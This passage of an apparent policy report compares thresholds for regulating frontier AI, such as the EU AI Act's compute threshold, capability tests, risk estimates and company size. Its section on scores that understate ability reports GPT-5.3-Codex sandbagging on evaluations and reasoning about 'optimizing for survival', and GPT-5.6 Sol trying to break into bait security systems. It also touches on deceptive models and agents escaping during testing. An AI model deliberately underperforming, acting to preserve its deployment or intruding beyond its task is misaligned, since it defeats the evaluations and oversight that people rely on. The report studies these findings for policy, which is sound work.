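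Since then the EU has amended the Act, apparently without changing the threshold. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, so the Commission began enforcing them on 2 August with the 2023 threshold still in place. By early December there was no public sign of a delegated act to change it.

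Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, five days earlier than other accounts do. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests covered safety, security and outside testing, while others went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and missing summaries of their training data. Neither group seems to have covered operation counts, so the requests are unlikely to show how reliably companies calculate them.

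### Correcting the threshold one model at a time

Because the threshold can misclassify models, the AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below 10^25 if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. It considers factors such as test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The Commission says a model's autonomy can also be decisive, which matters for agents.

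R1 was an obvious candidate for designation as a model with systemic risk. Out-Law thought it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider designating a popular DeepSeek model. But the Commission has not publicly confirmed designating R1 or any other model below the threshold, and it named none in its answers from April 2026. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to protection for trade secrets (European Commission's *Article 52*).

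Designating R1 would also have had little immediate effect. The Commission would treat R1 as the same model as V3, because DeepSeek built both on the same pre-training run, and models on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If Moonshot built K2.5 on the pre-training of Kimi K2, which came out in July 2025, K2.5 may have the same grace period. The Commission treats such versions as one model for legal certainty, because nobody has found a good way to determine when a changed model becomes a new one. A company can therefore keep improving an old base model for two years before the Act's duties apply to it.

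Designation also depends on the Commission noticing the model, because a company doesn't have to notify anyone about a model below the threshold. The Commission could hardly have missed R1, which made headlines around the world, but it could miss a less famous model with a specialised dangerous ability. Officials would also have to gather evidence and defend their decision. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, so every designation can create recurring work for the office.

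The other correction lets companies above the threshold argue that their model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Meta could eventually make a strong case for Llama 3.1 405B using the scores in the table. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end from that moment. The Commission can also set conditions for reassessing the model, which is useful when the evidence is uncertain. The Commission has announced no successful challenge so far.

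Rebuttal could remove most outdated models without any change to the threshold, but each model would need a separate procedure. A delegated act that removed them all at once would save effort for both the Commission and the companies. If the act only raised the threshold, however, the Commission would still need to designate models like R1.

### How American rules provide for change

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was among the easiest compute-threshold rules to update. It directed the commerce secretary to define which models were subject to its reporting requirements and to revise the definition regularly. The 10^26 threshold applied only until the secretary issued the first definition.

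President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any publicly known model had exceeded its main threshold of 10^26, so the threshold could not be tested on a publicly known model while the order was in force. Grok-3, the first model known to exceed it, came out a month later. The revocation fell on the day DeepSeek published R1, but the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its election platform six months earlier, before OpenAI released a preview of o1.

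State legislatures have kept more control over their thresholds. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have let a state agency set the threshold from 2027. Its successor, SB 53, sets it at 10^26 in the statute itself. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. New York copied California's definition into its own law, so it would have to pass an amendment to match any change California made.

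California requires a review of its threshold every year. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold "when necessary" but sets no deadline for deciding whether a change is needed. However, the Commission can act on its own conclusions, while California's Department of Technology can only report to legislators. A better clause would set a fixed date for each review and give an office the power to act on the result.

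### Why the number stayed the same

Updating the threshold was technically hard because officials had no agreed estimate of how fast algorithms were improving, poor data on closed models, and two sensible purposes that called for opposite changes. The recommended increase could also have excluded many of the best models of 2025, so leaving the threshold alone may have done less damage than following the advice, at least for that year.

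But this doesn't explain why the Commission failed to decide. It had known about both problems since the spring of 2025, had a study with specific proposals, and needed no new law. If it thought 10^25 was still the best available number, it could have said so and explained why. It could also have designated R1 without settling where the general threshold belonged, but it put off the criteria for designation.

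Other parts of the AI Act are late for reasons that have little to do with progress in AI. The standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The European standards bodies published the first of them only in October 2026, and by then the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has mainly relied on technical talks with companies. Such talks can improve a company's conduct without producing a formal decision. In October 2026 the Commission again faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

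The delay in changing the compute threshold was therefore mainly institutional. The EU took only eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, to propose and adopt an amendment that needed the agreement of both Parliament and national governments. Companies and governments wanted that amendment because many of them could not meet approaching deadlines. The compute threshold had no such deadline. The governments pressing hardest to change it wanted it to cover fewer models, although its most visible failure was that it had missed one.

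The Commission can revise the compute threshold for 27 countries, but it had not done so in the three years after negotiators settled on the number. This weakens the case for making an international agreement adaptable by giving a standing body the power to revise its numbers. A treaty body would probably face the same uncertainty about efficiency and the same pressure from governments with companies to protect. It would at least need a deadline for deciding and a rule for what happens to the threshold if it misses that deadline.

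## Triggers based on what a model can do

When the European Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it needs evidence of the model's abilities or impact. Under a capability-based trigger, every case depends on evidence of ability. The rule's designers name an ability that worries them, choose tests for it, set a threshold score, and decide what a developer must do once a model reaches that score.

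Suppose a government fears models that can break into hospital computers without human help. It could have experts build 20 imitation hospital networks and require the developer of any model that breaks into at least 10 of them to check its users' identities. The rule would apply whether training took 10^24 operations or 10^26. But whether a model triggered it would depend on how closely the imitations resemble real hospital networks, how many tools and how much time the testers give the model, and whether anyone runs the tests at all.

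The EU's version of this trigger concerns general ability compared with that of the best models. AI companies have written policies about particular dangers.

### High-impact capabilities in the AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if "indicators and benchmarks" or other suitable methods show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have such capabilities. For individual designations, Annex XIII lists seven criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results (including the model's autonomy and access to tools), reach among businesses, and the number of registered users. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of these criteria, so none has a fixed weight. Officials can therefore respond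 to an unusual model, but its developer can't predict whether they will designate it.

Lawyers can also dispute what a high test score proves. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because the Act separately defines systemic risk by its effects on matters such as public health and safety. On that reading, the Commission would have to show that a model is dangerous as well as capable. The Act's text better supports the simpler reading that high-impact capabilities are enough. A model needs to meet only one of the conditions in Article 51, and under the recital, a model with high-impact capabilities should be considered to present systemic risks.

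A model must also be general-purpose before any of this applies. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biological model, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, including those related to weapons, but finds the Act ambiguous about whether a biological model is general enough to be covered. A specialised model could therefore meet every test for dangerous abilities and still fall outside the rule.

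### A proposed score and cut-off

The Act doesn't say which tests show high-impact capabilities. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published six outside studies in October 2025 to help fill such gaps. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), combines several existing tests into one score. The study represents its authors' views, not the Commission's.

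Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of test scores that best captures the differences between models. Using results from more than 30 models on four tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues obtained

score = 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH level 5 − 5.25

MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge, MATH level 5 consists of hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming. Each result enters the formula as a fraction, so 70 per cent is 0.7. The study's illustrative cut-off is 0.99, which is GPT-4o's score. A model that gets 61 per cent on all four tests scores 0.94, just below the cut-off, and one that gets 62 per cent scores 1.04, just above it.

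Few developers would have to run every test. In the study's example, a model scoring below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro is out of scope after that test alone. A model scoring below 40 per cent on GPQA Diamond or below 45 per cent on MATH level 5 is excluded at the next step. Only the remaining models need the more expensive tests, which in the full proposal include repairing software and building machine-learning systems.

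This design would very probably have covered R1. R1 scored about 24 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which adds nearly 0.8 to its score, so it could have reached the cut-off even if it had done noticeably worse than GPT-4o on the other tests. However, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, by 14 points. A cut-off based on a model from May 2024 would by now cover many inexpensive distilled models that are far from the frontier.

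Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this and recommended updating the tests and the cut-off every six months. In 2025 they already suspected that HumanEval had become too easy to distinguish the leading models. A capability threshold doesn't need adjusting for better algorithms, but its cut-off goes out of date as the leading models improve, and its tests become too easy. The Commission hasn't revised any number since 2023, and a capability threshold would require it to maintain a set of tests, weights and instructions.

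A general score can also miss a particular danger. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model with unremarkable general scores may still help with cyberattacks or weapons. He recommends adding tests for specific harms, but says they are still under development.

### Thresholds set by developers

AI companies' first policies with capability triggers focused on specific harms. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the testing group ARC Evals, now METR, helped Anthropic write the first of these policies, which Anthropic published in September 2023. OpenAI published its own in December.

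OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for abilities that could plausibly cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must also be measurable, the danger must be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and the harm must be immediate or irreparable. Three fields currently meet all of these criteria.

| Field | High | Critical |
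|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full process with laboratory tools and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
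| AI research | Helps as much as a skilled mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months |

OpenAI requires a model at the High level to have adequate safeguards before release and strong security during development. A model at the Critical level must also have safeguards during development. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for the Critical level, so it promised to "halt further development" of any model at that level until it had specified them.

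Anthropic makes a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons, with a CB-1 threshold for known weapons and a CB-2 threshold for novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

### What replaced compute as the test schedule

A company with capability thresholds still has to decide when to test its models. In 2023 OpenAI based this decision on compute. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes the company's commitment to evaluate models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Effective compute counts algorithmic improvements as additional compute.

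Reasoning training made this schedule hard to follow. It took far less than a doubling of compute but, by Epoch AI's estimate, improved o1's performance on science questions as much as three doublings of pre-training compute would have. In principle, effective compute would include that gain, but developers can measure the gain only by testing the model, so they can't use effective compute to decide when to test.

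The 2025 framework has no such schedule. It instead covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. This includes agents used only inside the company, the release of a model's weights, and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that OpenAI could now improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". The company therefore runs automated tests before each covered deployment and brings in experts for slower studies when the results justify them.

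Compute can still be useful for forecasting. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, has them estimate how much training compute would take their models past the threshold scores on capability tests. Developers can use this estimate to see when a model may soon cross a threshold, but they rely on the tests to determine whether it has.

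### From GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card* placed that coding model below the company's High threshold for cybersecurity, but predicted that models would cross it "in the near future". Less than three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the first model that the company was treating as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI used three sets of tests, each with a pass mark that served as a warning. On the first, a set of professional hacking puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On the second, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. On the third, CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications, it scored 90 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex.

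OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because its results were not consistent enough. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks three times each, so if that judgement rested on CVE-Bench, the difference was about three attempts out of 102. A pass mark on such a small test can't separate two models precisely.

The outside evidence was less alarming. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on Irregular's challenges than the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking, though it ran the two models in different scaffolds. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of planning long attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that even excellent results on its own tests would not prove High capability, because the simulated networks lacked active defenders. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability, but applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule that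 out.

GPT-6 Astra reached the next level seven months later.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex may be High | Training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring of conversations, and identity checks for frequent users of risky functions |
| 7 August | Astra may be Critical | A pause in Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, and monitoring of all Astra use with tools |
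| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers only, and monitors that can stop unauthorised actions |

Most users noticed little difference at the High level. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sent suspicious requests to a less capable model and expected this to affect very little traffic.

The safeguards for Astra required far more resources. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, but that pause followed the Hugging Face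 attack, in which Astra had no part. It isn't possible to say how much the threshold alone would have slowed OpenAI down.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final decision. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the flaws might have appeared in the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version too, and used two previously unreported flaws. When experts tested Astra on a well-defended browser, it produced an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

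OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that failed to meet its new security rules and let other training continue. It could argue that it had by then met the condition for continuing, which was to specify the necessary safeguards. However, it had said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI therefore worked out what Critical safeguards required while preparing a model that needed them, and outsiders had no earlier standard to judge the result against.

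### Results that come late

Tests can identify a dangerous model however its developer made it, so they suit efficient, distilled and reasoning models well. But a developer can test a model only once it exists. By the time OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, staff could already misuse it or a thief could steal it. Some abilities come to light even later, and Recital 111 of the EU AI Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market.

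Developers can reduce the delay by testing unfinished versions during training. They can also prepare early, as OpenAI promises to do when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI's November 2025 forecast for the High level was correct. These measures work much better for gradual progress than for a sudden jump between two tests.

Testing also costs money and staff time. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a test is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. A developer that ran all six of their proposed tests could therefore spend up to $6,000 and 18 working days. That is trivial for a frontier company, but training the s1 student cost about $14. Under the tiered design, most weak models would not need the full set, though even the first test would burden thousands of people who fine-tune small models.

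### Scores that understate ability

A low score may understate a model's ability if testers set too small a token budget or the model refuses to answer. On a test of practical biological knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or only partly answered 30 per cent of the questions, which made its score appear to drop. OpenAI counts such answers as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and Irregular had to restart it each time.

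In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what users may achieve. It tests with the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. METR's framework sets pass marks below the level that would cause real concern, which leaves a margin. The drawback of such margins is that they also bring in some models that don't have the dangerous ability.

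A model may also recognise a test and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a reason to. In some cases the model's written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The sandbagging didn't change the model's classification, because OpenAI was already treating it as High in biology. Sandbagging would matter more for a model near the Critical level.

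OpenAI's policy is to find a test that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. That estimate is hard to calculate without knowing how often the model held back. Apollo could identify some cases from the model's reasoning, but this works only while models write out their reasoning in a form people can follow.

Models' ability to recognise tests also makes it harder to measure how they tend to behave. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) explains that the EU's code of practice asks developers to evaluate these tendencies as well as capabilities. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left nearby security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into these systems in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but a model that recognised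 the bait would produce the same result.

Testers can look only for dangers that someone has named. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and moved nuclear weapons and self-replication to a list for further research, so no fixed threshold applies to them. Vanschoren warns that fixed tests can miss unforeseen ways of causing harm, and recommends open-ended probing by experts and monitoring after release. A compute threshold applies even when no one has named the danger, which is a reason to keep one as a trigger for broader tests.

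### Relying on the developer

In the Astra case, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own staff, recommends whether to release a model, but the company's leaders can overrule it. OpenAI promises outside testing only when it thinks a deployment warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". It may also weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the 2025 version isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

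OpenAI's classifications nonetheless worked to the company's disadvantage, which is some evidence of good faith. Hobbhahn and colleagues add that developers use ordinary test scores to attract customers, so a company that deliberately scored badly would damage its own reputation. That deterrent is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, because few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens.

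Outside testers offer better protection. Irregular and Apollo examined a nearly finished version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI said in August that government agencies would test Astra. But OpenAI invited these testers and decided what to do with their results.

Legislators have begun to give these policies some legal standing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. A duty to publish a framework makes a company's promises easier to check, but a company that also chooses the thresholds can comply with a weak framework.

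In the JRC study, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend giving the authority more control. It would choose the tests, specify exactly how to run them and possibly keep some questions secret. They would ban companies from training on the test questions to raise or lower a score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect violations. If the authority obtained a substantially better result than the developer with the same method, the authority's result would prevail. The authority would therefore need access to the model and enough skilled staff to repeat the tests.

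## Triggers based on risk or on the developer

A test can show that a model can break into imitation hospital networks. The harm it does also depends on how many criminals would use it and how well real hospitals defend themselves. A risk-based trigger accounts for these factors because it applies when the estimated likelihood and severity of harm exceed a set level. A developer-based trigger applies to a company because of its size, spending or activities, regardless of the model. Lawmakers care about risk, but it is very hard to measure. They can easily measure a company's size, but it is a poor guide to what the company's models can do.

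### Setting a limit on risk

Regulators in other industries have long set limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators reject a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly accept a risk below one in a million. In many industries, a company whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

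For AI, a government would choose a harm and set the highest likelihood of it that it will accept. A developer would then estimate how much its model adds to that likelihood. Where a danger already exists, Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. It is less clear what to compare the model with. If developers can count their competitors' models as part of the existing risk, each can excuse a reckless release by pointing to the others.

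The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a government decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 1 percentage point. Without the model, 10 criminal groups each try four times a year, and each attempt has a 0.05 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^(10 × 4) ≈ 1.98 per cent

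The developer's experts expect the model to raise the chance of success per attempt to 0.06 per cent and to lead two more groups to try. The yearly chance of at least one success becomes 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^(12 × 4), or about 2.84 per cent. The model adds 0.86 percentage points, so the developer may release it. In the table, only the number of groups changes.

| Groups active with the model | Yearly chance of an attack (%) | Increase (points) | Within the limit? |
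|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.39 | Yes |
| 12 | 2.84 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 13 | 3.07 | 1.09 | No |
| 30 | 6.95 | 4.97 | No |

One more criminal group makes a permitted release forbidden, but nobody can count such groups that precisely, let alone predict how many a new model will attract.

### Using risk estimates to set pass marks

Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to set the pass marks for capability tests. In the example with 12 groups, the risk stays within the limit as long as attackers who use the model succeed in no more than about 0.063 per cent of attempts. Experts would judge which test score corresponds to that success rate, and the company would adopt that score as the pass mark. The company would then only have to run the test, whose result is much less uncertain than a risk estimate.

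The pass mark still depends on a guess about the number of groups, but the experts make that guess before the company has a finished model that it is eager to sell. A common measure of risk also lets a company compare its pass marks for different dangers. Otherwise, it might unknowingly tolerate far more risk from hacking than from biology.

There are several reasons not to rely on the estimates directly. AI has caused few large incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about criminals and weak points in society. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates, which regulators could counter by having different assessors estimate each step of an attack. Even with a perfect estimate, regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues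 cite a survey in which the accepted yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

For now, they would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for instance, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

### An attempt to estimate cyber risk

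Eighteen months later, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made one of the first systematic attempts to produce such estimates, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The project, led by SaferAI, covered nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, the researchers estimated how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes per year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Together, these give the expected damage per year.

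*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general form of their method. The method starts with the risk when attackers use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how each of the four factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete particular test tasks. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of possible totals.

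Nine security experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and a process like this takes weeks or months. To cover the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, Claude's estimates of the chance of success were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. In the invented example, 12 groups is 60 per cent fewer than 30, so a disagreement of that size is realistic. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times Claude's.

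In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the best AI of October 2025 increased the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but argue that publishing them lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. They also point out that a company that measures only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. That is a good reason to keep improving the estimates, but for now, a regulator who had to prove in court that a model exceeded a risk limit would probably lose.

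### Counting the people who use a model

The number of people who use a model is much easier to establish. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study published by the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It focuses mainly on bias. A chatbot with a slight political slant has little effect on any one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use it. Even a model far from the frontier can have this effect, so neither a compute threshold nor a capability test would detect the danger.

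The AI Act's criteria for designating a model already include its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

Röttger and colleagues propose that companies serving many people report monthly how many users sent each model more than a set number of requests. An authority would add up the reports for each model. The total would include people who use a model through another company's product. If a travel company builds a chatbot for a million people using a developer's API, a connection that lets other companies' software use the model, the developer sees one customer, but the travel company would report the million. Some people would be counted twice, though Röttger and colleagues expect this to make little difference.

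The study rejects public figures such as downloads because they don't show how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. It also advises against exempting low-revenue companies from reporting, because a small company can serve many people. People who run a model privately for themselves would not count. The study leaves open whether the AI Act allows an authority to demand these reports.

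Reach is a poor measure of the dangers that most rules for frontier models address. Röttger and colleagues themselves doubt that wide use alone could cause a catastrophe. A criminal planning an attack counts as one user, even if he runs a thousand agents, and an unreleased model has no users outside the company. Regulators can use reach to add models to their lists, but a low user count doesn't justify leaving a model off.

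### Rules for particular uses

A government can also regulate what people do with AI, as the EU does with its list of high-risk uses. A law that covers software for ranking job applicants applies whether the model behind the software was trained by distillation or downloaded for free. Changes in how developers train models therefore hardly affect such a rule, but lawmakers may find it difficult to describe the uses.

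Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, illustrate this with HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions that materially affected people's access to jobs or to services such as loans and insurance. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

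A narrower definition would fix the problem in that example, but Ball and Ramakrishnan raise another objection that better drafting can't resolve. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users can't detect or correct this, and they may be the victims. A list of commercial uses also doesn't cover an agent that escapes while its developer is testing it.

### The case for regulating companies

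Ball and Ramakrishnan would place the main duties on the few large companies that develop the most advanced AI. They argue that American law already regulates banks and insurers largely this way, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulators instead examine each product, since a drug normally doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies resemble banks. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after writing the paper.

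Some of the risks they describe don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a discovery that would let a foreign government build powerful models, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also create a danger by connecting a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons to a weaker model that has it.

With a rule for companies, regulators also don't have to define when an altered model becomes a new one, a question that has caused trouble in the EU. A company could instead report regularly on any important new abilities it had found in its systems. Epoch AI sees a similar benefit in regulating organisations, because it avoids disputes about which kinds of computing to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law applies only to models with dangerous abilities, developers have a reason not to look for those abilities. A company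 covered because of its spending doesn't have that reason, since it is covered whatever it finds.

Their sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the duties can begin before a model exists. They would also have applied to OpenAI before and during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, regardless of whether the agents' model counted as being on the market.

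A developer might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among several companies. Courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, and with so few developers at the frontier, the attempt would be easy to spot. Spending is also harder to hide by moving work around. Ball had earlier warned in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that a developer could split a training run among data centres so that none was large enough to have to check its customer's identity, but the developer would still have to pay for every part of the run.

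Spending is also hard to define. A company like Google does many kinds of AI research, and someone would have to decide which salaries and chips count towards the $1 billion. Casper and colleagues recommend leaving out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that extra safety testing doesn't push a company over a threshold. They recognise that companies may then describe ordinary development as safety work, so they would require an itemised account that officials can audit.

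An efficient company such as DeepSeek might fall outside the rule. Pre-training V3 and turning it into R1-Zero took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.5 million at the company's assumed rental price. To reach $1 billion in a year, DeepSeek would have had to spend about 180 times that amount on everything else. It hasn't published its total spending, so outsiders can't tell whether it reached $1 billion.

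### The $500 million revenue test

California and New York use revenue instead of research spending. Their heaviest duties apply to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check because companies already calculate it for investors and tax authorities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state before it passed SB 53, mentions revenue and the number of employees as suitable thresholds if legislators want to protect start-ups.

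The revenue test was therefore never meant to find dangerous models, and it can't do so alone. A start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing falls below the revenue threshold, however powerful its models are. A company that keeps its best model for internal use earns no revenue directly from it. Both states also combine the revenue test with their compute threshold, so R1 would not have made DeepSeek subject to these duties, whatever the company's revenue.

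Governments can also make all frontier developers join an organisation that regulates them, as American stockbrokers have to. An article in Lawfare reports that officials in the executive branch are considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Under the article's proposal, the organisation's rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body, and the proposed governance structure is meant to prevent this. The law would still have to define a frontier developer.

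### What each trigger misses

| Change in AI | Risk threshold | Use-based rule | Developer's spending or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Covers the added danger if experts can estimate it | Hardly affected | Covers large companies however they train |
| Distillation | Covers the student in principle | Hardly affected | Misses small companies that learn from a large one's model |
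| Open weights | Depends on guesses about what strangers will do | Covers businesses with a listed use, but private users are hard to find | Covers a large developer's release, but not changes by others |
| Agents | Needs a new estimate when tools or permissions change | Misses unlisted tasks, such as paying bills | Covers a large developer's own agents, but not most companies that build on its models |

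Suppose a company with 15 employees downloads an open model, trains it on a few thousand answers from a stronger model about breaking into computers, and publishes the result. Judging by the s1 experiment, the training might cost less than $100 in chip time. The company is far below both financial thresholds, and its model may have too few users for its reach to matter. A risk threshold would apply in theory, but the company couldn't afford months of work by nine experts, and the regulator might never hear of the model.

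Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of companies made them, legislators could write a separate rule for those companies. If many people had them, governments might consider restricting who can possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such restrictions would affect personal liberty, and doubt they would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

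Some foreign developers are large enough to meet a size test, but the law can be hard to enforce against them. An American state can write a law that counts a Chinese company's worldwide revenue. If the company has no staff, property or paying customers in the United States, however, the state has little power to make it comply. Changing the trigger from compute to revenue or risk does not solve this problem.

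### Combining triggers

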